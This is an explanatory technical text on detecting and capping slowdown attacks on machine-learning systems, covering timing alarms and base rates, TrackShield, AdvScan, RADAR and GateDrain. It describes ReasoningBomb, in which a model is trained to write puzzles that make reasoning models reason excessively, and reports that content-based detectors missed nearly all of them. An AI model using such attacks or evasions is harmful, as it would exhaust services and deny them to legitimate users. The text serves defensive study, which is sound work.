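Classifier A would pass almost any slowdown test, yet its timing reveals the diagnosis. Classifier B would fail, but an attacker who sends the 900-millisecond image learns only that their own image was slow. Real systems often have both problems. Early exits, for example, leak information and also let attackers slow the model down. *Speedbumps* (2026) describes an attack that makes speculative decoding less efficient.

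Classifier C passes both tests because it takes as long to classify every patient's photograph as B takes to classify the worst crafted image. A clinic that classifies 10,000 photographs a day, one after another, would need 2.5 hours of computing with C and about 17 minutes with B.

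## Telling hostile inputs from hard ones by their cost

Slowdown tests and leak tests compare groups of inputs that the tester has already labelled, but the operator of a live service has no labels. Each input arrives once, usually from a stranger, with no unaltered original to time it against. An alarm based on inference time therefore has to compare the input with other people's harmless inputs.

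### Setting a threshold

An operator can build a simple alarm by recording how long the service takes to process harmless inputs, picking a threshold that few of those times exceed, and flagging any later input that takes longer than the threshold. With 10,000 harmless timings, only the slowest 100 exceed a threshold at the 99th percentile. The alarm should then flag about 1% of future harmless inputs, as long as they resemble the recorded ones.

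The operator needs a separate time threshold for each task and each range of input lengths. Suppose a language model takes up to 5 seconds to answer a one-line question and up to 60 seconds to summarise a long report. A single threshold of 60 seconds would miss an attack that makes a one-line question take 40 seconds, while a single threshold of 5 seconds would flag most summaries.

An alarm based on clock time would also need retuning for each device, and it would go off when the chip overheated or another program used the processor. For these reasons, *TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a defence for object trackers, counts tracks and matches instead.

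Another drawback of waiting for the total time is that the system has already done the work by then. The operator can instead flag a request as soon as it passes the threshold, or try to predict how long it will take. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes predictors that estimate, before a model generates anything, how long it will reason. They predicted longer reasoning for questions that cause needless reasoning than for ordinary ones. Such a prediction could save computation, but it doesn't show whether the sender meant harm.

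### When attacks are rare

Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is hostile, and the alarm flags 90% of hostile inputs and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are hostile, and the alarm flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless inputs. Only about 8% of the 1,089 flagged inputs are hostile.

The same alarm is much more useful when attacks are common:

| Hostile inputs | Hostile inputs flagged, per 100,000 | Harmless inputs flagged, per 100,000 | Share of flagged inputs that are hostile |
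|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.09% for half the flags to be right when 1 input in 1,000 is hostile. Raising the threshold would lower that rate, but the alarm would then miss more attacks. A rate that small is also hard to measure, because only about nine of 10,000 harmless timings would exceed the threshold.

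How much these errors matter depends on what the operator does with flagged inputs. An operator who blocked them all would refuse 11 harmless inputs for every hostile one. *PD³F* (2025), a defence for language models, instead gives lower priority to requests that look likely to need a lot of computation, so a harmless user whose request is wrongly flagged waits longer. It also cuts off excessive output. Gu and colleagues report in their survey that the two measures together increased access capacity under attack by up to 500%.

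### Slow because the task is hard

The 1% false-alarm rate holds only while harmless inputs stay the same, but they often change. In the harmless videos that Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues used, the tracker stored an average of 9.6 tracks in the quietest and 41.5 in the busiest. An alarm calibrated on the quietest video would probably go off throughout the busiest. TrackShield's alarm is designed to avoid this by learning what is normal for each scene as it runs, but a sudden crowd can still look like an attack.

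A difficult proof can also make a language model produce a long output, and so can an easy question. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes reasoning models that write tens or even hundreds of times as much as ordinary models on trivial problems, for little gain in accuracy. The excess can be worse when a question is missing information. A model may detect the gap early on, then keep rechecking its reasoning and generating guesses about what the user meant.

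Hard inputs can also be easier to attack. In *Image recognition time for humans predicts adversarial vulnerability for models*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2022) sorted photographs by the shortest viewing time people needed, on average, to recognise the object, then ran increasingly strong attacks on image classifiers. The classifiers resisted these attacks better on photographs that people recognised quickly than on those that took several seconds. Defences against adversarial images also helped significantly more on the easy photographs.

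The times in that study are human viewing times, so they don't show that the classifiers took longer over hard photographs. An ordinary classifier performs the same operations on easy and hard photographs. But in a network with early exits, the photographs that people need longer to recognize might also take longer to classify. Suppose such a network takes 100 milliseconds on easy photographs and 200 on hard ones, and an attack that adds no time fools it on 20% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. With equal numbers of each, three-quarters of the successful attacks would be on hard photographs, which are the slow ones. But an alarm set at 150 milliseconds would flag every hard photograph, including the harmless ones.

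Mayo and colleagues also report that two standard test sets consist mostly of easy photographs, although hard ones are common in real use. If inference time rises with difficulty, an operator who sets the threshold with such a test set will get more false alarms than expected.

### ReasoningBomb: attacks that look like hard questions

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, trained a language model to write short, natural-sounding puzzles that make other models reason for as long as possible. They first trained it on example puzzles, with a limit of 128, 256 or 512 tokens per puzzle, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for puzzles that led to longer reasoning. Running the target model to score a puzzle took 23 to 191 seconds, and longer for better puzzles, so they trained a small predictor that estimated the length of the reasoning in about 0.2 milliseconds. They also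 rewarded variety, because without it the model kept writing nearly the same puzzle.

The predictor was correct about 71% of the time when picking which of two puzzles it hadn't trained on would cause longer reasoning. This rough ranking was enough to train an attacker, but an operator who used the predictor to flag individual prompts would make many mistakes.

Liu and colleagues tested the puzzles on ten models. Seven had open weights: DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2, Nemotron-3 and two versions of Qwen3. The other three were the commercial models Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, all of which now have successors. The version of the puzzles with a 256-token limit produced the longest answers, averaging 18,759 tokens including the reasoning. The table compares these answers with answers to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition.

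| Model | SimpleQA | AIME | ReasoningBomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 1,158 | 11,926 | 18,759 |
| Claude 4.5 | 401 | 9,591 | 24,701 |
| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 2,222 | 6,783 |
| Gemini 3 | 781 | 11,534 | 21,646 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 791 | 18,136 | 21,538 |
| Kimi-K2 | 48 | 3,325 | 2,688 |

On average, the attack produced answers 16 times as long as the factual questions did, but only 1.6 times as long as the maths problems did. An alarm based on length might work fairly well on Claude 4.5, where the attack's answers were 2.6 times as long as the maths answers. It would do badly on DeepSeek-R1, where they were only 19% longer, and on Kimi-K2, where the harmless maths problems produced longer answers than the attack.

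#### The detectors it passed

Liu and colleagues tried to detect the attack on one of the Qwen3 models, using the puzzles with a 512-token limit. One detector checked the prompt by combining a filter for improbable text with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which judged whether the prompt seemed designed to cause excessive reasoning. This detector missed 99.8% of the puzzles. Another, which had GPT-4o read the first 2,000 tokens of the answer, missed 98.7%. Together they missed 98.4%. The prompt detector caught every prompt from two earlier attacks, including the largely meaningless ones from Engorgio.

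Neither detector used time or total token count, so these figures don't show how the attack would do against an alarm that did, but they do show that it is hard to judge a puzzle by its content. The answer detector flagged 1.3% of the attack's answers and 1.1% of the answers to AIME problems, so it barely distinguished them. Reading more of each answer might help, but as Liu and colleagues point out, waiting for the whole answer would defeat the purpose.

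#### How much of a server the attack can occupy

Liu and colleagues also simulated a server that handles one request at a time. The harmless requests were 100 SimpleQA questions, and they replaced up to 10% of these with ReasoningBomb puzzles. The table shows the effect of 10% hostile requests under different limits on answer length.

| Length limit | Computing time spent on the attack | Harmless requests per minute, without and with the attack |
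|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 27.4% | 9.65 → 6.90 |
| 8,000 tokens | 43.0% | 8.69 → 5.73 |
| 16,000 tokens | 57.2% | 7.89 → 4.36 |
| 32,000 tokens | 64.3% | 8.52 → 4.28 |

The figures in the last row are not fully consistent. If the attack takes 64.3% of the time, harmless requests should fall to about 3 per minute, not 4.28. The harmless questions in that run were probably quicker to answer than those in the run without an attack, which can easily happen with only 100 questions.

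The attack's share of computing time depends more on the harmless requests it is mixed with. If computing time is proportional to the number of tokens, the average lengths in the earlier table also give the attack a share of 64%. If the other 90% of requests were AIME problems, its share would be only about 15%. The same attack can therefore use most of the computing time of a service that answers short questions but have a modest effect on one that solves hard maths problems, where it would also be harder to spot.

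### Alarms that measure power or work

The survey by Gu and colleagues suggests sparsity monitors for zero-skipping chips, but these would probably raise many false alarms because the crafted images increased energy use so little. In *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, Müller and Quiring compared the activation sparsity of 1,000 ordinary photographs with that of 200 crafted images. This comparison shows how the groups differ but doesn't give a monitor's error rate.

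The pattern of a device's power use can reveal more than its total energy use or running time. In *AdvScan*, Paul and Zuzak (2026) measured the power that two microcontrollers drew while running small networks for recognising digits, photographs and spoken commands. They recorded the patterns that harmless inputs produced for each possible answer. AdvScan then compared each new input's pattern with the harmless ones for the answer the network gave, and flagged the input if its pattern differed too much.

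Paul and Zuzak tested AdvScan against attacks that cause wrong answers. In 318,400 tests, it missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms. They report that it caught 99.984% of the attacks, which implies roughly 250,000 attacks and 70,000 harmless inputs. With no false alarms in that many harmless inputs, the false-alarm rate under the same conditions is probably below about 0.004%. At that rate, more than 95% of flagged inputs would be hostile even if only 1 in 1,000 of all inputs were hostile.

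Paul and Zuzak acknowledge that AdvScan can't distinguish an attack from a hardware fault, an ageing chip or a model update, and that the operator has to recalibrate it from time to time. They tested an attacker who knew the threshold and weakened each attack until AdvScan stopped flagging it. By then the attack no longer caused a wrong answer. But this attacker only made the alterations smaller and didn't search for ones that produce a normal-looking power pattern. Running the check on the same chip as the model raises the time per answer from about 1.0 to 2.6 milliseconds.

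For reasoning models, it may be more useful to detect unproductive reasoning than hostile prompts. In *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a monitor called RADAR that sorts a model's output into direct answers, useful reflection, excessive reflection and endless loops. It uses the number of tokens so far and the model's attention (the weight the model gives each earlier token), especially how attention shifts from the prompt to the model's own text. RADAR averaged about 90% accuracy across five models and could detect abnormal trends before repetition began. Adjusting the model's attention in those cases reduced the share of answers that ended in loops by 9.8 percentage points.

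The 90% figure doesn't show how often RADAR mistakes useful reflection for excessive reflection, the error that would hurt people with hard questions. RADAR also needs access to the model's internals. Still, it addresses a problem that a length threshold can't, since a useful proof and a loop may both reach 8,000 tokens.

Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues give error rates for TrackShield's alarm, which adds up how far the tracker's counts are from their usual values. The table shows the results for one 400-frame video at four alarm thresholds. The accuracy score is for the harmless video, which scores 57.6 without TrackShield.

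| Alarm threshold | Attacked frames flagged | Harmless frames flagged | Accuracy score on the harmless video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94.8% | 99.8% | 17.4 |
| 6 (default) | 94.8% | 5.2% | 56.5 |
| 8 | 91.8% | 0.5% | 56.8 |
| 10 | 91.2% | 0.5% | 56.8 |

Raising the threshold from 6 to 8 removes nine-tenths of the false alarms and misses only a few more attacked frames. But the test was easy, because the team calibrated TrackShield on harmless frames of the same video and the attack multiplied the number of stored tracks by about 80. An attacker could aim for a smaller increase that stays below the threshold, much as Raptis and Stratigopoulos tried to keep decision time from revealing their attack on spiking networks.

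### Limiting work without judging the input

A work cap limits how much work enters a computationally heavy stage, regardless of who sent the input. Gu and colleagues point out in their survey that an attacker can search for inputs that an alarm misses, but can't trick a cap into misclassifying an input because a cap doesn't classify inputs. The operator decides in advance how much work to allow, and the system doesn't fully process harmless inputs that need more.

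TrackShield uses both methods, and its tests compare them. Its cap is always on and applies to the three stages in which the tracker matches existing tracks with new detections. For the main test, the largest numbers allowed were:

- 24 tracks and 20 detections in the first stage
- 4 tracks and 19 detections in the second
- 2 tracks and 4 detections in the third

The tracker compares at most 24 × 20 + 4 × 19 + 2 × 4 = 564 pairs per frame, no matter how many false objects the attacker adds. The team based each limit on the 99th percentile for harmless frames.

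The alarm works separately from the cap. When the alarm goes off, TrackShield limits the number of new tracks per frame. If it goes off in at least three of the last five frames, TrackShield also deletes suspicious-looking tracks, such as new ones that have seldom matched a detection.

The next table shows the effect of these measures against SlowTrack, the attack that fills a tracker with false tracks. The last column gives the number of frames that took the whole system, including the detector, more than 50 milliseconds.

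| Test | Average tracks stored | Tracking time | Late frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless video, no defence | 20.5 | 3.27 ms | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 1,678 | 139.90 ms | 100% |
| Attack, alarm only | 365 | 44.18 ms | 100% |
| Attack, cap only | 490 | 12.62 ms | 79.6% |
| Attack, both | 1.8 | 6.27 ms | 0.7% |

The cap alone reduced tracking time by 91%, compared with 68% for the alarm alone. Most frames were still late with only the cap, because the detector uses most of the 50 milliseconds. The cap limits how many tracks enter the matching stages, but the tracker still stores the others and predicts where each one will move. Their number kept growing during the test, so a longer attack would probably have caused longer delays. Deleting tracks when the alarm went off solved this problem.

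A version of TrackShield helped much less with BoT-SORT, which also compares objects' appearance. Under attack, it cut tracking time only from 26.65 to 10.94 seconds per frame. The appearance comparison took about 10.85 of the remaining 10.94 seconds because it ran on every detection before the cap applied.

### What caps cost harmless users

#### Lost objects

TrackShield had little effect on accuracy on the harmless video. At the default setting, the tracker missed 4,007 of 12,075 real objects, counted frame by frame, up from 3,860. At least one of TrackShield's six limits took effect on 11% of harmless frames. The team had set each limit at the 99th percentile, but different frames can exceed different limits.

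Under attack, TrackShield produced its results on time, but they were almost useless. With the alarm threshold at 10, the tracker missed 12,047 of the 12,075 real objects. Without any defence, it missed 8,263 and reported 189,508 false ones. A gentler version that spared new tracks still missed more than 95%. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues argue that even poor output, if prompt, gives a vehicle's other safety systems a chance to respond. But those systems need a warning that the output is unreliable. Otherwise the vehicle might treat a nearly empty list of objects as an empty road. The alarm could provide this warning even if it couldn't stop the attack by itself.

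#### Truncated answers

In the ReasoningBomb simulation, lowering the length limit from 32,000 to 4,000 tokens cut the attack's share of computing time from 64.3% to 27.4%. But the ten models needed about 12,000 tokens on average for an AIME problem, so a 4,000-token limit would cut off many correct solutions. DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 18,000 tokens, which exceeds even a 16,000-token limit. Liu and colleagues note that providers often choose limits of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens for this reason, although the attack does the most damage at those limits.

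Asking the model to reason briefly is gentler than imposing a cap, but the survey by Gu and colleagues notes that the request doesn't enforce a limit. The model may not follow it, and a hostile user may be able to remove it.

#### Refused users

In *GateDrain*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) studied systems that send an input to the cloud when the local model isn't confident, as the split classifier of Hong and colleagues does. Altered inputs can fill the cloud queue even if users make no more requests than usual. As a defence, the team limited how many requests each source could send to the cloud and gave priority to verified users.

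Per-source limits don't stop an attacker who creates many fake identities, so the team also tested a limit on total cloud requests from unidentified users. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, this reduced the 99th-percentile delay for harmless requests during such an attack from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But the system refused 52.1% of legitimate cloud requests from unidentified users, up from 2.8%. The local model had to answer those inputs, and estimated accuracy for all harmless users fell from 89.7% to 85.5%.
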